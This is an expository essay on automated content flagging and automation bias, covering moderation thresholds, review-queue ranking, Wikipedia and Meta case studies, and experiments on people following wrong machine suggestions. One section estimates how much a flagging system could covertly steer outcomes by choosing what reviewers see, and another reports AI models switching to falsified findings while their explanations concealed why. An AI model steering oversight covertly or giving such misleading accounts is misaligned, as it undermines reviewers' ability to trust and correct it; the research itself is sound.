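Someone has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. When a flag only puts a post in front of a reviewer, a false alarm wastes a minute of paid time. When software also hides the post in the meantime, the author of a joke or a news report loses an audience. A miss harms other people, such as the target of harassment. Research can estimate how often each mistake happens and how much distress it causes, but deciding how many hidden jokes are as bad as one threat that stays up is a value judgment. That judgment can be inferred from a platform's threshold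 for removing posts. If a platform removes posts only when it is at least 90% sure they break the rules, it acts as if a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a miss.

The same judgment affects which model a platform should buy. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, scores each one by

R = (1 − π)·FA + π·λ·Miss

where π is the share of posts that are harmful, FA is the share of harmless posts the model flags, Miss is the share of harmful posts it fails to flag, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 5% of posts are harmful. Model A flags 2% of harmless posts and misses 40% of harmful ones, while model B flags 10% and misses 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, A is much better, at 0.039 to B's 0.100. If a miss is ten times as bad, B wins with 0.145 to A's 0.219.

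The benchmark's results changed in the same way. Qwen2.5-32B did best in most settings, but OLMo-2-7B did best when harmful content was rare, and Gemma-2-9B did best only when harmful content was common and missing it was heavily penalized. Rescaling a model's probabilities made them more accurate without changing any labels, so calibration could not determine which model to use.

### When there are more flags than reviews

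The threshold rule assumes that someone will review every flagged post. When reviewers can't keep up, the ranking decides what they see.

Suppose reviewers have time to check 2,000 posts, and the model has found 2,000 possible harassment posts and 2,000 possible scams. Each possible harassment post has a 0.6 probability of breaking the rules and will get 100 more views if it stays up. Each possible scam has a 0.3 probability of breaking the rules and will get 1,000 more views if it stays up. For simplicity, suppose the reviewers make no mistakes.

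If the software ranks posts by p, the reviewers see only harassment posts. They remove 1,200 violations and prevent 120,000 harmful views. If it ranks by p times views, each harassment post has a ranking value of 60 and each scam post 300, so the reviewers see only scams. They remove 600 violations, half as many, but prevent 600,000 harmful views, five times as many. The classifier's scores and errors are the same in both cases. Splitting the reviews equally would remove 900 violations and prevent 360,000 harmful views.

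Each of these rankings is technically sound. Ranking by p makes sense for a platform that wants to enforce its rules in as many cases as possible, while ranking by p times views makes sense for one that wants fewer people to see harmful posts. A platform could also weight views by severity. If it considered a view of harassment more than five times as bad as a view of a scam, harassment would move back to the top.

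Facebook has a reason to favor posts with more views, because it measures "prevalence", or how often people see violating content, rather than how many posts break the rules. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter its sample as a post with one. This makes sense for scams, where each viewer is a potential victim. It works less well when someone humiliates a student in front of 100 classmates, since the main harm is to the student and doesn't grow much with each additional view.

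The threshold also affects how much the ranking matters. With a threshold of 0.1, the model flags all 4,000 posts, and the ranking determines which half the reviewers examine. If the threshold were 0.5, the model would flag only the harassment posts, and the reviewers could examine them all, whatever their ranking. A platform that lowers its threshold to be cautious without hiring more reviewers therefore shifts influence to whoever designed the ranking.

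### An upper limit on steering by selection

Information theory limits how much a system could steer through selection alone. A system that picks 100 cases out of 10,000 chooses among roughly 10^242 possible sets, so its selection can carry at most about 800 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of that number), as much as 100 characters of plain text. A free yes-or-no ruling on a single post carries one bit, so choosing what to examine has about as many possible results as ruling freely on 800 posts. Choosing the order of the 100 cases would add another 525 bits.

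This figure is a capacity, not evidence that any system uses it. If the rule is to flag the 100 highest-scoring posts, the system has no choice once the scores are set. It has some freedom when many scores are nearly equal. Suppose 90 of the 100 places go to obvious cases and the last 10 go to posts from a group of 50 with nearly equal scores. Choosing which 10 of those 50 to flag carries about 33 bits.

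Reviewers who judge accurately limit the system further, since they won't remove a harmless post just because it was flagged. The system can still let a violating post stay up by not sending it to them. Choosing what such reviewers see is therefore better suited to protecting posts than to getting them removed.

### What flags did on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, ordinary users do most of the moderating. They check each other's edits and can revert them, restoring the earlier version of the page. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) measured how flags affected these decisions in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020.

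A machine learning system called ORES scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. An optional tool called RCFilters then marked edits in the list of recent changes with colored dots and highlights. Yellow meant "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". Users saw the orange and red flags by default and could add the yellow ones.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, comparing edits whose scores were within 0.03 of each cutoff. They left out bot edits and counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. They analyzed a weighted sample drawn from more than 14 million edits near the lowest cutoff, 2.3 million near the middle one and about 395,000 near the highest.

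The flags had large effects. At the yellow cutoff, the chance of a revert rose from about 5.6% just below to 17% just above. It rose from 25% to 47% at the orange cutoff, and from 73% to 80% at the red one. The steering effects were about 12, 22 and 7 percentage points for edits of nearly the same quality. The figure for red is the least reliable, because bots in some editions automatically reverted edits that passed that cutoff, so some of the jump may not involve human decisions.

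The effect also depended on whether the editor was registered. Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, and moderators tend to watch these unregistered editors closely. At the yellow cutoff, a flag raised the chance of a revert from 13.5% to 19.2% for unregistered editors and from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered ones. At the orange cutoff, the chance rose from 33.5% to 50.2% for unregistered editors and from 15.5% to 44.5% for registered ones. Without flags, moderators had left in place edits by registered editors that they would have reverted from unregistered ones. The flags removed much of that advantage, even though ORES itself was biased against unregistered editors. At the red cutoff, however, the flag had a somewhat larger effect on unregistered editors.

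However, flagging widened the gap in revert rates between registered editors with and without a profile page. Committed registered editors usually create one, so the lack of a page suggests a newcomer. At the yellow cutoff, a flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that moderators may never have been unduly suspicious of people without profile pages, or that the bias in ORES may have outweighed any benefit of flagging, but their data cannot confirm either explanation.

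TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked at disputed reverts, in which a third editor restores the edit. Among reverts of unregistered editors' work, the disputed share fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the orange cutoff and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the red one. They found no clear change at the yellow cutoff, or at any cutoff for editors without profile pages. They take the decline as a sign that flags led to fewer unfair reverts. But it may not reflect fewer mistakes, because the third editor may have seen the same flag and hesitated to restore an edit marked as damaging.

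Highlighting an edit makes it easier to notice and also makes it look more likely to be damaging, and the study cannot separate these effects. When reverts triple at the yellow cutoff, moderators may be opening three times as many of the flagged edits and judging them as they would any others, which would support the premise that flags affect which cases get examined. Or they may be opening the same number and judging the flagged ones more harshly, perhaps out of automation bias, which would support the premise that flags affect the verdict. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of which edits moderators opened, but the data cover only which edits they reverted.

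The study also doesn't show how much Wikipedia changed when it introduced the tool. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare the periods before and after, but revert rates varied too much over time. The evidence from Wikipedia therefore leaves open the third premise, that moderators spent less time on unflagged edits once they had flags to guide them. If they did, part of each jump would be a drop in scrutiny just below the cutoff.

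In a 2026 post on the blog copyrighteous, Hill writes that Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu have replicated much of the study and found that the results may also depend on differences between Wikipedia editions.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether tools should use cutoffs, since the cutoffs were arbitrary and made reverts arbitrary too. They point to Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which sorts edits by how likely they are to be vandalism. A sorted list would avoid the sudden jump at a cutoff, but its users would still examine the top edits first and might never reach the bottom.

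Volunteer moderators do not always follow the order in which the queue shows posts. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how Reddit moderators use their queue of reported posts, found that they handle items in many different orders. One put reports by people first because "humans are always a priority over machines". Others cared only about clearing the queue. If they clear it every day, the order affects how long a post waits but not whether anyone looks at it.

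### How large platforms rank their queues

Paid reviewers on large platforms have less freedom to choose what they review, because software assigns them each post. Meta says it decides what they should see first based on how much harm the content could cause, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Its reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported. Meta says much of this was minor or plainly harmless, which is a good reason for the change. The change also gave the company's own models much of the influence that users had held over what gets reviewed.

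How Meta combines these factors matters, as the harassment and scam example shows. One formula described in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* adds a constant to a post's predicted future views and multiplies the sum by the post's severity, so a severe post that hardly anyone will see still gets some priority. Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, list three rankings in use for human review: by p alone, by p times the post's recent views, and by p times the views it will probably still get.

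They argue that none of these makes the best use of reviewers, because nobody knows in advance which posts will go viral. In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check only one post per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period, and is then equally likely to do no more harm or to do 6 units in each of the next four periods. Under the usual rankings, the reviewer always checks the new video, so every text post goes unreviewed and does 10 units of harm. If the reviewer instead waits one period and checks only the videos that take off, they can also check half of the text posts, and the average harm falls to 8 units per period.

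Gocmen and colleagues derive a ranking method from this idea. In simulations with real viewing histories of YouTube videos and invented violation probabilities, it needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews than existing rankings to prevent as many harmful views. A better ranking can thus save thousands of reviewer hours, though the simulations don't show that the gain would carry over to a live platform.

Outsiders can seldom check whether platforms prioritize the most harmful posts. The best audit so far covers Twitter in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day, and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still up. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and the hateful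 tweets with the most engagement were, if anything, the least likely to disappear. After allowing for other differences, being a scam raised a tweet's chance of removal by 29 percentage points, while being hateful made no clear difference. The audit can't show whether these patterns came from Twitter's ranking, its filters or its reviewers.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested what AI could have done. No threshold caught most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless content, because the models confused hatred with ordinary swearing and insults. They were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so moderators who started with the highest scores would find a lot of hate quickly. But in a simulation with the number of moderators Twitter reported, this approach prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. It worked reasonably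 well in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets went almost unmoderated. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost an estimated 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. On these figures, the number of moderators Twitter hired for each language affected which hate stayed up more than any limit on what the models could detect.

Missed posts are a problem on newer platforms too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used human labels to check Bluesky, where people and AI moderate together. About 84% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated were unsafe, so most of its flags were justified. But 2.7% of randomly chosen posts were also unsafe. A platform can find the unsafe posts it missed only by sampling posts it did not flag, because its review records cover only flagged posts, a problem known as selective labels.

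AI is now also taking over the reviewers' work. In 2025, Meta began using large language models to remove posts from review queues when the models classified them as harmless with high confidence. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June 2026. Meta wanted that share to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

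When an AI rules on posts itself, its power is no longer hidden. But the remaining human reviewers depend more than before on AI to choose what they see. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk by as much as half and that the AI often removed posts it should have kept, especially in languages other than English. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because average results can improve while results in some languages get worse.

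### Meta's change of thresholds

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to the company's moderation thresholds in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025). Meta's filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and would remove content only at a much higher confidence level. For less serious violations, Meta would wait until someone reported a post. He called this a tradeoff in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer posts. In terms of the threshold rule, he gave false positives more weight relative to misses. He justified the change partly by the number of mistakes and partly by politics, describing the recent elections as a turning point toward free speech.

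Most of this concerned automatic removal, where the software decides. Waiting for reports changes how cases are chosen for review, because an insult that no user reports may never be reviewed.

Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million pieces of bullying and harassment, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had halved since the previous quarter, after the company raised thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems and added layers of review. By the second quarter, the decline was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

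However, as Social Media Today pointed out, a platform that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment doesn't improve. The share of removals that are wrong is more informative. Meta estimated it at 10% to 20% in December 2024. It was just under 10% on Facebook and just under 13% on Instagram in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are global and the 75% is for the United States, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the drop in mistakes came from removing fewer posts.

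The cost of the change should appear as more harmful content in front of users. Meta says that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its own work to reduce mistakes |
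| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labeled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share has roughly tripled, and Meta attributes part of the first increase to its effort to make fewer mistakes. The whole rise can't be attributed to the thresholds, because Meta narrowed some of its rules, changed its filters and retrained the people who label the samples, all within a year, leaving no unaffected group of users for comparison. Bullying on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in early 2025, or about one more view in 10,000, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

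Meta has started using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If that AI misses the same violating posts as the AI that flags them, the prevalence figures will understate the violations that moderation fails to catch.

### Does the power belong to the people who set the threshold?

A critic could accept all this evidence and still argue that checking systems have no power. Zuckerberg chose to raise the thresholds, Meta's engineers chose the ranking formula, and the models merely applied them. On this view, describing the systems as having hidden power distracts from the executives who should answer for these choices.

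The objection is right that Meta's executives, unlike a classifier, can be held responsible for a policy. It also fits the argument's conclusion that "whoever or whatever" makes the choices partly determines outcomes. But the person who sets a threshold controls roughly how many posts the system flags and how cautious it is, usually without knowing which posts those will be.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* that the threshold only partly determines which texts get flagged. They repeatedly trained language models to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The resulting models were about equally accurate on average, but for roughly 30% of the texts the verdict depended on the seed rather than on any executive's choice. The models disagreed even about some texts on which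 the human labelers had been unanimous. Verdicts were also more arbitrary for texts on LGBTQ topics than for texts labeled as misogynistic or misandrist.

Random seeds add only luck on their own, but they give power to a developer who can train 50 equally accurate models, compare what each one flags, and pick a favorite. Researchers have already used this freedom for a good purpose, by choosing the fairest of several equally accurate models. Someone else could choose the model that is most lenient toward a particular political party. Its average accuracy would not reveal this, so the executive who set the threshold might never find out.

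The same threshold can also have different effects across languages or after a model update. Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech models performed especially badly in non-European languages, so a single worldwide threshold would produce different mistakes in Arabic and in German. Wikipedia's developers adjusted the cutoffs in RCFilters over the years as the accuracy of ORES changed and users complained or made suggestions. A manager who installs a new model but keeps the old threshold also changes which posts reviewers see, perhaps without realizing it.

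## Automation bias: following wrong flags and trusting the absence of a flag

Flags tripled the rate of reverts on Wikipedia, but it was unclear whether moderators were opening more of the flagged edits or judging them more harshly. Experiments get closer to an answer because the experimenter chooses what each person examines and knows which flags are wrong. Many have found automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of it, instead of checking for oneself. Acting on a wrong flag is a commission error, and missing a problem because no flag appeared is an omission error.

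### A simulated cockpit

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In the experiment, which she and two colleagues published in 1999, 80 students completed eight short simulated flights. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had a computerized aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes made mistakes.

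The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students with the aid missed 41% of those six, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed it 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would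 be safer to leave the engine running.

### Moving a decision and making it worse

Despite these error rates, students did better overall with the aid than without it, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7. The students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

Whether flags that steer decisions also make them more accurate depends on how often the system is wrong:

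change in accuracy = (1 − w)·G − w·L

Here w is the share of cases the system gets wrong, G is the gain in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right, and L is the loss on the cases it gets wrong. In Skitka's experiment, w was 12%, G was about 13 percentage points and L was about 52, for a net gain of 5 points. If the students had relied on the aid just as much, it would have lowered their overall accuracy once it got more than about 20% of events wrong, because the gains and losses cancel out when w = G / (G + L).

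The loss was four times the gain because the students already handled 82% of the ordinary events correctly on their own. A correct prompt could help only a little, while a wrong one could turn a correct response into an error. A checking system therefore has to be more accurate to help skilled people than to help beginners, unless the skilled people are also better at spotting its mistakes.

Most of the experiments below use systems that are wrong much more than 12% of the time, because researchers need many wrong flags to study how people respond to them. These experiments are good evidence about L, but they cannot show whether the same system would do harm at its normal error rate.

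### Why people rely on the machine too much

Checking takes effort, and people can avoid it by relying on a flag. Aviation Today quotes Skitka and her colleagues as writing that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." This is plausible, but her own results only partly support it. Students with the aid found the work just as hard as the others did, and they tracked the moving target no better, as they might have if the aid had freed some of their attention.

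People also try less hard when they share a task, and they may treat a machine as a partner who shares the responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they were asked after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. Having a human partner, who could have caught the aid's mistakes, made no measurable difference to either kind of error.

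Another possible cause is trust built up by a good record. A decider who has seen a system succeed many times has a reason to rely on it, and may not notice when it begins to fail. Trust did matter among the students, since those who believed that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the students underestimated the aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

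Time pressure makes these errors worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, that both experts and novices do this, and that simple practice does not fix the problem. Ward physicians and content moderators work under these conditions. Some of what psychologists count as bias may be a sensible use of limited time, as it is for the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

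### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Radiologists grade mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale of suspicion called BI-RADS. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

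| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. In those cases, even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct grade less than half the time.

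The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists may come partly from the help that correct suggestions gave them, so it does not measure the effect of wrong suggestions alone. They had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have graded the same 12 without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also notes that the AI was simulated. The figures therefore measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, at an error rate the researchers chose.

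In a smaller 2026 study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI and again with it. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions by one grade. The radiologists followed a wrong suggestion in 36% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after making their own judgment, they gave up a correct answer for it in 34% of cases. The two most experienced radiologists did so in 30% and 28% of cases.

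*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with nine readers, tested what happened when AI wrongly flagged a bulge in an artery on a brain scan. The false flags swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones, although each group was tiny. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the false flag, a drop of 40 percentage points. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

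Inexperienced readers may also gain the most from a correct flag. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 paper on finding collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved the most. In the paper's own results, emergency specialists also improved a great deal on subtle cases. A hospital therefore cannot avoid automation bias just by keeping AI away from its junior doctors, who may benefit from it the most.

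### What physicians did as an AI got worse

A system that worked well when a hospital bought it can deteriorate, for example after a change of equipment. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports an experiment on whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with suggestions from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

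The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so the physicians followed the AI in the 42% of cases they got wrong. A physician who had realized this could have classified all ten recordings correctly by choosing the opposite of each suggestion. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed.

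Half of the participants had to classify each recording on their own before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but it brought no overall improvement, and in the last block this group got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the other group. Their first answers had not become less accurate over the four blocks, so they could still recognize an abnormal heart sound, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians began to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

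The physicians with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone in the first block, and less accurate than physicians working without it in the other three. Letting the AI decide would have produced better answers in the first block, and switching it off would have been better in the rest.

The task was harder than usual because the participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students. But they also had unlimited time and no other work to do, which made it easier. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so that block's results cannot be attributed to the wrong suggestions alone.

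The decider may also be another AI system. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then let them consult an analysis tool that gave the opposite of the true finding. On questions it had first answered correctly, the weakest model changed to the wrong answer 83% of the time. The strongest did so in 1 of 13 cases, but in 10 of 13 when the same false finding was given in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. When the models changed a correct answer, they usually cited the image as their reason and almost never mentioned a conflict, so someone reading their explanations would not learn that a false finding had changed the answer. The study is a small pilot, so its percentages are rough.

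### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. US regulators approved it in 1998, and radiologists eventually used it on almost three quarters of the country's screening mammograms. They were supposed to read each image as usual before looking at the marks. If they had always done this, CAD could not have made them miss a cancer, because they would already have searched the whole image.

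Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested this with 60 sets of mammograms, half from women with cancer. They deliberately included many cancers that CAD had missed. CAD had left nine of the 30 cancer cases unmarked and had marked only the wrong places in another 11. Twenty readers saw the images with CAD's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

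| Cancers, by what CAD marked | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 46% |
| Only the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| The right place | 81% | 90% |

Recalling a woman means asking her back for more tests. The last difference could be due to chance, but chance would not easily explain the other two. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded them, readers with CAD still recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without CAD.

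The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and they added the group without CAD only after the first results had surprised them. But 12 of the 20 readers in the group with CAD were fully qualified radiologists, compared with 6 of 19 in the group without it, so better qualifications are unlikely to explain why the group without CAD found more cancers. The test also included an unusually high share of cancers that CAD had missed, and the readers did not know this. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, five thought CAD's marks had been more useful than in an earlier trial, although CAD had marked a smaller share of the cancers correctly this time.

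Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or they may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. In the second case, they were using CAD to judge whether a spot was harmless, when it was designed only to draw attention to spots.

Relying on the absence of marks can still be rational. CAD left marks on most healthy women's mammograms. Suppose that 1 woman in 100 has cancer and that the software marks 90% of the cancers but also 70% of the healthy cases. A mark then raises the chance of cancer only from 1% to 1.3%, and the absence of a mark lowers it to 0.3%, so a reader learns more from the absence of a mark than from its presence. The more often a system flags harmless cases, the less each flag means and the safer an unflagged case seems. But a reader who relies on the absence of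 a mark will be wrong about the 10% of cancers that the software misses.

Newer AI has produced a similar effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the UK's breast screening program read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. This is stronger evidence than the CAD comparison in one respect, because the same people read the same images both times.

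An eye-tracking camera showed that, on those cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane concludes that readers searched less when the AI's output was reassuring. But a 6% drop in that rate seems too small to explain why the detection rate almost halved. Many readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, although an average over the whole image could hide a sharper drop at the cancer itself.

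Readers unexpectedly did better with the AI on 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% with it and 21% without. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three areas of a healthy breast with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something there without AI, but only two did so with it. Readers may have taken the low scores as a sign that the areas were harmless. However, every reader did the AI round second, so some of the improvement could have come from having done the test before.

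### Who loses when the software misses a cancer

A study that averages over all readers and cases can miss these effects. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed a trial in which 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms with and without CAD. The original study had found no significant difference on average. Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers by the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled, and ranked the cancers by how many readers missed them without CAD.

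CAD had correctly marked most of the 45 easier cancers, and it raised the 44 less discriminating readers' probability of recalling one of them by 0.016, or about one extra cancer recalled in every 60. It lowered the six most discriminating readers' probability of recalling one of the 15 harder cancers by 0.145, or about one fewer cancer recalled in every seven.

The best readers did worst with CAD because a reader can only lose a cancer that they would otherwise have found. Weaker readers would have missed many of the hard cancers anyway, so an unmarked image made little difference to them. A false flag, by contrast, points at something an expert can inspect and reject, which is why very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study better than anyone else.

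This result is less certain than the others, because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. The six best readers were also ranked partly on how well they did without CAD, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time, whatever tools they use. Povyakalo and colleagues give a statistical reason to think that this tendency does not explain the result, but 0.145 is still not a reliable estimate for top radiologists in general.

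### What CAD did in ordinary clinics

CAD's marks changed radiologists' decisions. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study, tested 19 radiologists on mammograms that included 31 cancers missed at earlier screenings. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of their readings of these cases, up from 32% without it, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%.

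A 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton covered 43 US mammography facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection (CAD). At those seven, the share of healthy women who got a clear result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, the 2007 study caused a "firestorm of debate", and a group led by Matthew Gromet found instead that CAD helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls.

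Later work suggests that Fenton's team studied CAD at a bad time. A 2011 follow-up, summarized in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centers. The share of healthy women who got a clear result fell by only half a percentage point after centers adopted CAD, and the share of cancers detected did not change. The benefit that had justified paying for CAD did not appear either. Between 2003 and 2009, US radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

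These figures are compatible with a large effect on unmarked cancers. If CAD misses one cancer in ten and readers then become 25 percentage points less likely to find it, as in Alberdi's experiment, overall detection falls by only 2.5 points. Slightly better detection of the other nine could offset this. Women whose cancers CAD missed may therefore have been worse off even where the overall detection rate stayed the same.

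### Headlines without a warning

People may also treat the absence of a warning as a sign that something is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. Another group saw a "false" stamp on some of the false headlines, and was willing to share 16% of the stamped ones but 36% of the false headlines without a stamp. Presumably some of them assumed that a fact-checker had looked at the unstamped headlines and found nothing wrong.

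When the researchers also stamped some headlines as true, the effect disappeared. A missing stamp then suggested that nobody had checked the headline yet. So the effect depends on whether readers think unflagged headlines have been checked, and a platform can change that impression without checking any more of them.

The evidence for the effect is mixed. Clayton and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), found that "disputed" and "rated false" labels lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but did not significantly change belief in unlabeled headlines. In Pennycook's experiment, the effect was much smaller than the direct effect of a warning. But platforms can label only a small fraction of false posts, so a slight increase in belief in the unlabeled ones could outweigh a large drop in belief in the labeled ones.

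### When people overrule the system

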